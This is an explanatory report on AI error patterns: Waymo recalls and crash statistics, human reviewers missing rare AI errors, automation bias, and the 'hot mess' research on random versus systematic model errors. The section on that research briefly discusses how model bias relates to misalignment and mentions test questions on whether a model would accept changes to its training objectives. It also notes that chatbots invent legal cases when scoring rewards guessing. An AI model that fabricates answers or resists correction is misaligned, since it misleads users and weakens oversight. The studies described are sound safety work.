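Adding up the five recalls in this table gives nearly 20,000 vehicles, but they mostly cover the same cars at different times.

| Action | Vehicles | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation driving system |
| Flooded-road recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generations |
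| Construction-zone recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth generation, able to drive on freeways without a driver |
| School-bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Vehicles in NHTSA's review of the December recall |
| Closed-lane and traffic-control recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 each | Fifth and sixth generations |

According to NHTSA, the flooded-road recall concerned software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. Fleet growth probably explains most of the rise from 3,067 to 4,488. It cannot explain why the query covers 172 fewer vehicles than the recall it examines, though Waymo may have retired some cars in the meantime.

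St-Pierre describes the 2,895 vehicles as nearly three-quarters of Waymo's own fleet. That share fits the June count of 3,871, but 2,895 is only 65 percent of the 4,488 vehicles in the November recalls. Coverage of the November recalls also seems to have used the June figure. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes a report that put those recalls at 3,871 vehicles.

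### Crash rates and human drivers

Waymo does well when researchers compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. The company says its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes, Rivers reports.

Waymo researchers have also published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo crashes, taken from reports that NHTSA requires, with crashes of human-driven vehicles in the same areas, matched by vehicle and road type. Waymo's rate was significantly lower for crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with a suspected serious injury. Its rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 percent lower (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). None of the 11 crash types was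 significantly more common for Waymo.

An earlier paper from the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.8 for the human benchmark. Waymo has to report its crashes, but people often don't call the police after a minor one, so the researchers adjusted the human figures upward, using a federal estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 1.9, and Waymo's rate would be about 70 percent lower instead of about 80.

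Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober person in a new car. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, addressed the part about old cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer liability claims for bodily injury than human drivers of recent models with modern safety features. Liability claims don't depend on a police report either, but they mostly leave out crashes for which the other driver was responsible. Neither comparison isolates sober, attentive drivers.

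The largest gap in the evidence is recent freeway driving. The 56.7 million miles were driven on ordinary streets and ended in January 2025, before the software change that caused the school-bus fault and before any of the freeway incidents. Another limitation is that Waymo's staff did the analysis, although they used public crash reports that others can check.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison at that mileage. Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven. Even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower.

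### Fewer crashes, unfamiliar mistakes

A fleet can crash less often than people and still make mistakes that people would not, because much of the human crash rate comes from faults that software doesn't have, such as drinking, tiredness and looking at a phone. Suppose human drivers would have 280 injury crashes in 100 million miles, in line with the earlier benchmark. If software prevented 240 of these but caused 20 that no attentive driver would have, the fleet would have 60 crashes. That is close to the rate Waymo's researchers measured, but a third of the crashes would seem inexplicable to a human driver.

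A crash rate excludes near misses, so it doesn't reflect Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision. At the 2025 pace of two million miles a week, those incidents would amount to about one per million miles, though the true rate is probably lower because the fleet has grown. The rate per freeway mile would be higher, and that is the relevant rate for road crews.

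Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes individually. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day. Even if the first car through a gap in the cones finds the lane empty, a later one may encounter a worker. One software update can correct the whole fleet or, like the August 2025 release, give every car a new fault.

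Human drivers make some of these errors too. Five other vehicles passed the school bus in Austin, and people also drive into roadworks by mistake. But human drivers often respond differently once they have made the error. A driver who finds cones on both sides and workers ahead will usually realize the mistake and slow down, whereas Waymo's June recall concerned cars that could keep driving "at speed" through a construction zone.

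A low crash rate is good evidence that a fleet prevents injuries overall, but regulators also have to look for hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. For example, California's DMV banned Waymo from freeways before any of its cars had hit a road worker.

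## Why human checking lets the errors through

In most of these incidents, someone had the job of catching the error, such as the lawyer who signed the brief or the operator in Uber's test car. Many companies that use AI agents depend on the same safeguard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Experiments suggest that people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, so making a tool more accurate may reduce harm by less than the drop in its error rate implies.

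### How many errors get through

The detection rate is the share of errors that a checker catches. The number that the checker misses is

errors that get through = volume × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a law firm files 1,000 AI-generated citations a year, 20 percent of them are wrong, and its lawyers catch 90 percent of the wrong ones. Then 20 errors get through (1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10). The firm switches to a tool with an error rate of 2 percent. Its lawyers now see so few errors that they check less carefully and catch only 30 percent, so 14 get through (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.70).

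The new tool makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that reach a court falls by less than a third. If the firm then files 43 percent more citations, the number of errors reaching a court returns to 20. If the lawyers had kept catching 90 percent of errors, only two in the original 1,000 citations would have reached a court.

Checking less can be a sensible response to a better tool. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who minimizes the total time a draft takes, including the time that a missed error costs later. The best amount of checking is

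checking time = κ × ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

Here *q* is the share of drafts that contain an error, κ is the average time it takes to find one, *R* is the time it takes to fix, and *c* is the later cost of missing it. Below the threshold *q*†, checking costs more time than it saves. In Lijo's example κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, which puts the threshold at about 0.85 percent. The formula then gives these results:

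| Drafts with an error | Checking time per draft | Errors caught | Errors that get through per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

Between the first two rows, the better tool saves more than 11 minutes a draft but prevents no errors. Before stopping checks, the worker would also need evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. To be 95 percent confident of that, they would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

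The model assumes that the worker knows the error rate and counts all the time lost to a missed error, but often somebody else loses that time. A worker who loses only 60 of the 600 minutes has a threshold of 10 percent and would not check the tool with a 2 percent error rate, so 20 errors per 1,000 drafts would get through.

### Rare targets

Research on this problem began in the Second World War, when British radar operators on long patrols missed more submarines the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review from the US National Academies, describes how the psychologist Mackworth reproduced the problem with a simulated radar display. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments, people also detected a smaller share of signals when signals came less often.

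Experts at work show a similar pattern. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 hospital radiologists. Only about 1 percent of the cases the radiologists saw had cancer, and they missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same images in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. Besides seeing cancer more often, the laboratory readers knew they were in a study, but that could explain the result only if it made them more careful than they are with real patients.

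People seem to keep their ability to recognize a target when it is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals were no less prone to this than novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high. The effect was also stronger when people learned after each trial whether they were right, which seldom happens at work.

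Researchers disagree about what else contributes to these misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people could avoid many of them if allowed to correct their answers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mostly to drifting attention.

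Detection drops more steeply in the law firm example, from 90 to 30 percent, than in the mammogram study, where it fell from 88 to 70 percent. At 70 percent detection, the firm would miss six of the better tool's errors instead of 14. Larger drops occur when targets are extremely rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players spotted 92 percent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

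### How well people check AI output

Reading an AI draft differs from searching an X-ray, but research on other kinds of automation suggests a similar problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable, but at every level of reliability they caught fewer than people doing the task by hand.

Studies have found that people checking AI output miss many errors, even when errors are common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of the largest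 errors but only 29 percent of the smallest, so a tool could be harder to check if its remaining mistakes are subtle.

A better tool loses most of its benefit only if people were checking well before they adopted it. If the firm's lawyers had caught only 30 percent of errors with the old tool, 140 would have got through, and the new tool would cut that to 14, the full tenfold improvement.

Neither study varied how common the errors were. Lijo did something close to that with an AI reviewer instead of a person. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. This supports the model's logic but isn't evidence about how people behave.

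### Doctors who received wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

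The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right 90.5 percent of the time in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. These averages appear to include the three cases with good advice, so the effect on the other three was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

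The trial was small, used fictional patients and made the advice wrong half the time. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

A run of correct answers may make people more trusting. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

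Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's, then switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7 percent understates how often wrong advice misled people, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

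*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public. Automation bias was 9.0 percent in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Participants had committed to an answer first, which may partly explain the low figures.

Motivation could matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that found strong effects used paid online participants who had no stake in the answer. Doctors in the Pakistan trial also showed automation bias, but they weren't treating real patients.

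### Fluent wording and the cost of checking

Fluent, confident wording probably makes errors harder to notice, but the evidence is indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible and identifies no study that tested it directly. The closest evidence comes from *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), in which people judged whether AI answers about a document were right. Explanations written by a language model made them faster, but also more reliant on the answers and worse at spotting the wrong ones. Passages retrieved from the document also saved time, without the same rise in reliance. A direct test would show some people a false claim in confident wording and others the same claim in hesitant wording.

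There is better evidence that effort matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to fix an AI system's mistakes when fixing them took extra work.

Even quick checks can take hours when there are many of them. People using the editing tool in *Beyond the Chat* (2023) took 44 seconds on average to verify a change. At that speed, the law firm would need about 12 hours to check 1,000 citations. Someone checking the old tool's citations could find an error about every four minutes, but with the new tool they could find one only every 37 minutes.

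Errors of omission take far more work to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but nothing in a brief indicates that a controlling case is missing. To find that out, the lawyer has to redo the research that the tool was meant to spare them.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, in which 70 percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check at least some of the time. People may overstate how often they check, and checking only some of the time can let many errors through.

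### Showing uncertainty

A warning could direct people's limited effort to the answers that need checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw an uncertainty rating for the AI's whole answer reported searching the web for 51 percent of wrong answers and 40 percent of right ones. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens produced no significant difference. The whole-answer rating therefore helped, but people still judged about half of the wrong answers without searching. Such a rating can help only if it tracks real errors, and chatbots often report high confidence in almost everything.

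General information about accuracy works less well. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024), 645 people without medical training looked for cancers in mammograms, most of them with computer prompts. Telling people how accurate the prompts were did not reduce misses, and it increased false alarms when the prompts found 33 or 67 percent of cancers. People can't tell which prompt is wrong from an overall accuracy figure. Kelley and colleagues also found that people disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to guidance on checking results.

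### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people to decide first has some of the best support. In an earlier experiment, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared showing prompts together with the mammogram and showing them only after people had searched it themselves. Searching first reduced misses without adding false alarms. Letting people request the prompts worked less well because few did.

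A related approach presents evidence for and against the possible answers and leaves the choice to the user. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested it on people choosing which legal provision applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, people given evidence for and against chose correctly 28 percentage points more often than people given a recommendation with an explanation.

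Both methods lose some of the time AI saves. Someone who reads a mammogram before seeing the prompts has already done most of the job, and a lawyer who researches a question before consulting a chatbot may not need the chatbot.

### Making errors less rare for the checker

If people miss errors because they expect none, an employer can plant some for them to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one team tried seven methods, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. Those bursts also raised false alarms. Results in medical settings are mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known test cases was no better than having a second person read each image.

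Adding reviewers can fail as well. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10 percent of cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1 percent of them, and a majority vote of seven people missed more. Voting helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. In a field experiment on a medical labeling platform, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20 percent of the real work but raised them to 50 percent of the practice images that gave feedback. This reduced misses, as did asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no.

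### Software as the first reader

Unlike human checkers, software doesn't become less reliable through boredom when errors are rare, but most of its warnings may be false. The legal citation checker that Liu and colleagues tested caught every nonexistent case, though its false alarm rate is unknown. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports false alarms for tools that check reference lists. When 2 percent of references are fake, only about 16 percent of the flags from the best independent tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are correct. For a program designed alongside the test, about one in four flags is correct.

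Those flags could still be useful. Suppose software with 16 percent precision flagged 18 of the law firm's 20 wrong citations. It would also flag about 95 correct ones. The lawyers could look up all 113 in less than an hour and a half, compared with 12 hours for all 1,000. Errors would make up 16 percent of what they read instead of 2 percent, so they should be less inclined to assume a citation is correct. If they caught 70 percent of the flagged errors and checked nothing else, about seven errors would get through, half as many as before.

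### When people and AI do better together

People working with AI often do better than they would alone, but they do not reliably do better than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two later trials, one on managing patients and one on diagnosis, in which AI did help doctors. Doctors working with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

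The *EduPanel* figures suggest how human review can make answers worse overall. Suppose a reviewer catches 44 percent of errors, wrongly disputes 10 percent of correct answers, and overrules the AI each time. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the reviewer fixes up to 88 and spoils 80. If only 20 are wrong, the reviewer fixes up to nine and spoils 98. At these rates, review does more harm than good once the AI's error rate falls below about 19 percent.

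Training and the way people work with the AI may explain some of the better results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that AI helps doctors more when they have been trained to use it, or when the process has them work through the case with it. But the doctors in Pakistan had training too, and flawed advice still misled them. A reviewer is much less likely to reject a correct answer when there is a record to check it against. A lawyer who finds a cited case in a legal database has no reason to remove it, but a doctor who doubts a correct diagnosis may have only a second opinion to check it against.

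## Whether the errors are random or systematic

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask again. If the error was random, the second answer will often differ, which is a useful warning. If it was systematic, the same wrong answer will come back and seem to confirm the first. For the same reason, a company that runs a model several times to reduce errors will reduce only the random ones.

### Splitting the error in two

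Statisticians traditionally separate bias from variance by training a model several times and comparing the versions. Hägele and colleagues instead take one finished model and run it many times on the same task. They split its error as follows:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the spread of the individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

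error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

The simplest case is a yes-or-no question that a model answers correctly with probability *p*. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average is *p*, which falls short of a perfect score by 1 − *p*. Then

bias² = (1 − *p*)²

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

error = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*

Dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*, so error-incoherence on a single question is simply the model's accuracy. This table compares it with the consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, (2*p* − 1)²:

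| Right answers in 30 runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model that is right 27 times in 30 has the highest error-incoherence in the table, although most people would call it fairly dependable. Its score is high because its few errors are exceptions to what it usually does. A model that never fails has no score because it has no error to divide.

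The measure is more informative when it covers many questions. Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance across all the questions by the total error. For yes-or-no questions, this gives an average of *p* weighted toward the questions the model most often gets wrong. The two hypothetical agents both succeed half the time, but Agent A, which always succeeds at five tasks and always fails at the other five, scores 0, while Agent B, which has an even chance at every task, scores 0.5.

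Pooling also lets a single question change the score substantially. If a model answers each of ten questions correctly 27 times in 30, the pooled score is 0.9. Adding an eleventh question that it always gets wrong doubles the total error, from 1 to 2, and leaves the variance at 0.9. The score falls to 0.45, although the model's behavior on the first ten questions is the same.

When there are more than two possible answers, the score also depends on what the tester compares. Suppose a chatbot always invents a case when a lawyer asks for one. If the tester marks each answer right or wrong, the chatbot's error-incoherence is 0. If the tester compares the case names, the squared-error version of the measure gives a score of (1 − 1/*n*)/2, where *n* is the number of invented names the chatbot picks from with equal probability. The score is 0 for one name, 0.25 for two, and close to 0.5 if nearly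 every run produces a new name.

### The "hot mess" experiments

The phrase comes from a 2023 essay by Sohl-Dickstein, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, which proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Five scientists ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well one consistent set of goals explains their behavior. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the scientists who ranked coherence disagreed widely, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that clever behavior may look incoherent to people who don't understand the plan behind it.

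Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and their colleagues then tried to measure the relationship. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current reasoning models in the summer of 2025, on several kinds of task:

- multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU)
- 500 software problems from SWE-bench, where unit tests check the model's code
- questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives

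Each question had at least 30 runs. For the science and general-knowledge questions, each model answered every question three times with each of ten sets of sample questions placed before it. The variance therefore includes the effects of both irrelevant context and chance in the model's word choice.

The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Long reasoning usually goes with hard questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. They split the runs at the median length and found that the two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence, meaning its errors were less likely to repeat.

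Setting a larger reasoning budget did not have this effect; it slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be more a result of inconsistency than a cause of it, since a model that switches between several answers will probably write more before choosing one.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the errors that remained became more systematic as the models grew. On the hardest ones they became more random, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

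Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The largest had about five million parameters, compared with 32 billion for the largest Qwen3 model, so this result may not apply to commercial systems.

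### Objections and revisions

RobertM (2026) soon objected on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that the paper's term "incoherence" suggests far more than the measure shows. A model with tiny errors can score almost 1 if its bias is even smaller than its variance, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly "coherent". The yes-or-no example supports this objection, because the score rises as the model gets better at the question.

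RobertM also distinguished bias caused by inability from bias caused by having a different goal. A small model can miss the target every time because it can't do the calculation, without having another goal. This distinction is a serious problem for the paper's link between bias and misalignment, but it doesn't affect the measurements.

RobertM argued that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or increased as models got larger. With Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. One of the paper's researchers replied that two of the three settings, the survey and the optimizer experiment, showed a clear rise in error-incoherence with intelligence. RobertM's argument is stronger, because the survey records people's opinions and the optimizer experiment uses tiny models. The third setting, which tested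 real language models on benchmarks, had mixed results.

One reader objected that random behavior can be the best strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses. This matters little for court citations or school buses, where users want the right answer every time. Another considered the main finding trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But a mistake that a model repeats on every run counts as bias. Error-incoherence does not automatically rise with difficulty, and on a single yes-or-no question it falls.

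Longer runs may also end in more varied answers because a long argument can justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one, which may justify only one or two. The pattern would then come from the question, whatever model was answering it. Splitting the runs on each question at the median length doesn't rule this out. The correlation between length and inconsistency would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence about how models reason. The small effect of reasoning budgets is another reason to be cautious about treating length as the cause.

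The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One of them wrote under RobertM's post that calling the phenomenon "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. That term describes whether a model's errors are consistent across repeated samples, not how many errors it makes or whether the errors within one long answer fit together. The same researcher agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Another admitted that the team had written its blog post much more hastily than the paper.

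The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence" for the measure. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". They also changed "complex tasks" to "long tasks" in a statement about where variance dominates, which is closer to what they measured. But they kept their forecast of failures that resemble industrial accidents. A reader who defended much of the paper against RobertM considered the paper "extremely weak evidence" for such a forecast.

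### Being right every time

Newer models also make intermittent errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as the wording or the objects but keep the same logic.

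The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also scored the models by a stricter rule, giving credit for a family of four questions only if the model got all four right on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent under this rule. All five reached 100 percent when one success in four attempts was enough, so the problem was mainly that they did not answer consistently.

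Scores for individual models show how differently the errors can be spread. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 percent of single answers right and passed 92.4 percent of the families. If it had been equally likely to slip on any question, and each slip had been independent, it would have passed about

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70 percent

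The model's errors must therefore cluster in certain families of questions. If they all fell in the 7.6 percent of families that it failed, it got roughly 29 percent of the answers in those families wrong. The model systematically has trouble with certain types of question, but whether it gets any one attempt wrong is at least partly random. A user who knew the difficult types could avoid most of the errors, but one who tried a single example of each type would probably fail to identify some of the difficult ones.

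According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 316 of the 544 difficult questions (58 percent) include an image, but errors in visual perception account for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31 percent of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text, perhaps because a model that has misread an image then reasons from the wrong facts.

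Rojas notes that a model with 96 to 98 percent accuracy can still fail most multi-step jobs. If every step has to succeed and the errors are independent, a model that is right 96 percent of the time will fail more than half of all 17-step jobs. At 98 percent accuracy, it will fail more than half of all 35-step jobs. If the errors instead cluster in certain kinds of task, a job that avoids those tasks could run much longer without failing, while one that depends on them, for example by counting objects in photographs, might fail early.

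The exam doesn't measure how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts. They also looked for questions where a failure would seem absurd. The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable. According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores. They might also do badly if they had to give 16 correct answers in a row.

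Some visual errors vary much less. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder test of visual perception, all eight models failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions (16 percent) in all three runs. If each attempt had an even chance of success, all 24 attempts would fail on only about one question in 17 million. Some of these questions may not be impossible for the models, since a question with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt would still go unsolved 8 percent of the time. But most of the failures are clearly systematic, and models from different companies share them.

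### Sorting the incidents

An incident is normally a single run, and one result is not enough to calculate a variance. Classifying an error as random or systematic therefore depends on what investigators learned about the cause, or on whether the same error happened again.

| Incident | What could change between runs | What recurs | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* | The names of the cases | Supplying a case even when the model knows of none | Systematic habit, random details |
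| False titles from Aesthetify's chatbot | The title it gave the doctors | Giving them a specialist title they lacked | Systematic habit, random details |
| Text invented by Whisper | The invented words | The recordings that set it off | Mostly systematic |
| Uber crash in Tempe | Probably little, with the same sensor data | No expected path for people crossing outside a crosswalk | Systematic |
| Waymo cars passing school buses | The place and the traffic | Driving past stopped buses, even after a recall | Systematic |
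| Air Canada's refund advice | Unknown | Unknown | Can't be classified |

The invented cases seem random because a lawyer who repeats the request may get different case names. But the tendency to invent cases is systematic, and scoring rules that reward guessing may encourage it. Aesthetify's chatbot also combines seemingly random details with a systematic tendency to err.

The Whisper study offers a rare chance to estimate error-incoherence for a deployed system, because Koenecke and colleagues ran every recording twice. Whisper invented text in both runs for 125 recordings and in only one run for 62. Two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so half the number of disagreements, 31, estimates the total variance. The average number of failures per run, 156, estimates the total error. This gives

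error-incoherence ≈ 31 ÷ 156 ≈ 0.2

About four-fifths of the error was therefore systematic, meaning that the same recordings tended to produce errors again. The true share may be higher, because the study missed text that was identical in both runs. Comparing the exact wording would show more variation, as it does with the names of invented cases.

In Tempe, the car's software would probably have produced the same sequence of labels for the woman crossing the road if it had run again on the same sensor data. Its repeated switching between labels looks erratic, but variance refers to differences between runs. The lack of a predicted path and the discarding of her earlier positions were both part of the design, so the same faults could have affected another pedestrian with a bicycle on another night.

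Whether the school-bus violations are random or systematic depends on how the task is defined. Waymo's cars presumably stop properly for most school buses, so if every stopped bus counts as the same task, the violations are rare exceptions and error-incoherence is close to 1. But if the task is one exact arrangement of bus, lanes and traffic in which the software classifies the car as being in the way, the car may fail every time. Engineers need the second description because it identifies something they can change. Recurrence after a recall suggests a systematic fault, but it doesn't prove that there is only one. In the Austin case, for example, a remote worker had given the car the wrong answer.

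Air Canada's chatbot can't be classified because only one conversation is on record and the cause of the error is unknown.

Most of these failures were therefore erratic only in the sense that they surprised the people who relied on the systems. Where there is evidence about repetition, the error tends to recur under the same conditions, and the differences are mostly in the details.

The incident record probably makes errors look more systematic than they are. A fault that affects every user is more likely to be noticed than a slip that happens once. Investigators also look for causes that someone can fix, because a report without one would be less useful to them. Random errors could therefore be common in everyday use but rarely appear in the record.

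### Repeated sampling and redesign

Running a model several times and combining its answers reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, and the bias stayed the same. For a yes-or-no question, the error after averaging *E* answers is

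(1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*E*

If a model gets a question right 27 times in 30, collecting ten answers instead of one reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.019. The error stays at 1 on a question that the model always gets wrong, no matter how many answers the tester collects.

Most users need one answer instead of an average, so they would take a majority vote. Three votes raise accuracy from 90 to 97 percent if the errors are independent. But if the model is right only 40 percent of the time, three votes lower its accuracy to 35 percent. Voting among different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and the eight models in *HumanSightBench* had hundreds of mistakes in common.

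Repeated sampling can also expose a guess without correcting it, as when Kalai and colleagues had a model abstain whenever its two answers disagreed. Random differences between the answers then signal a systematic habit of guessing, but the check fails when the model gives the same false answer twice. Looking up the case in a legal database works whether or not the answers agree.

Hägele and colleagues point out that combining several attempts is often impractical when a system's actions are irreversible. A self-driving car can compare several predictions before it moves, but it can't undo driving past a school bus. Variance also tends to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it, so an agent may need checks during the task as well as at the end.

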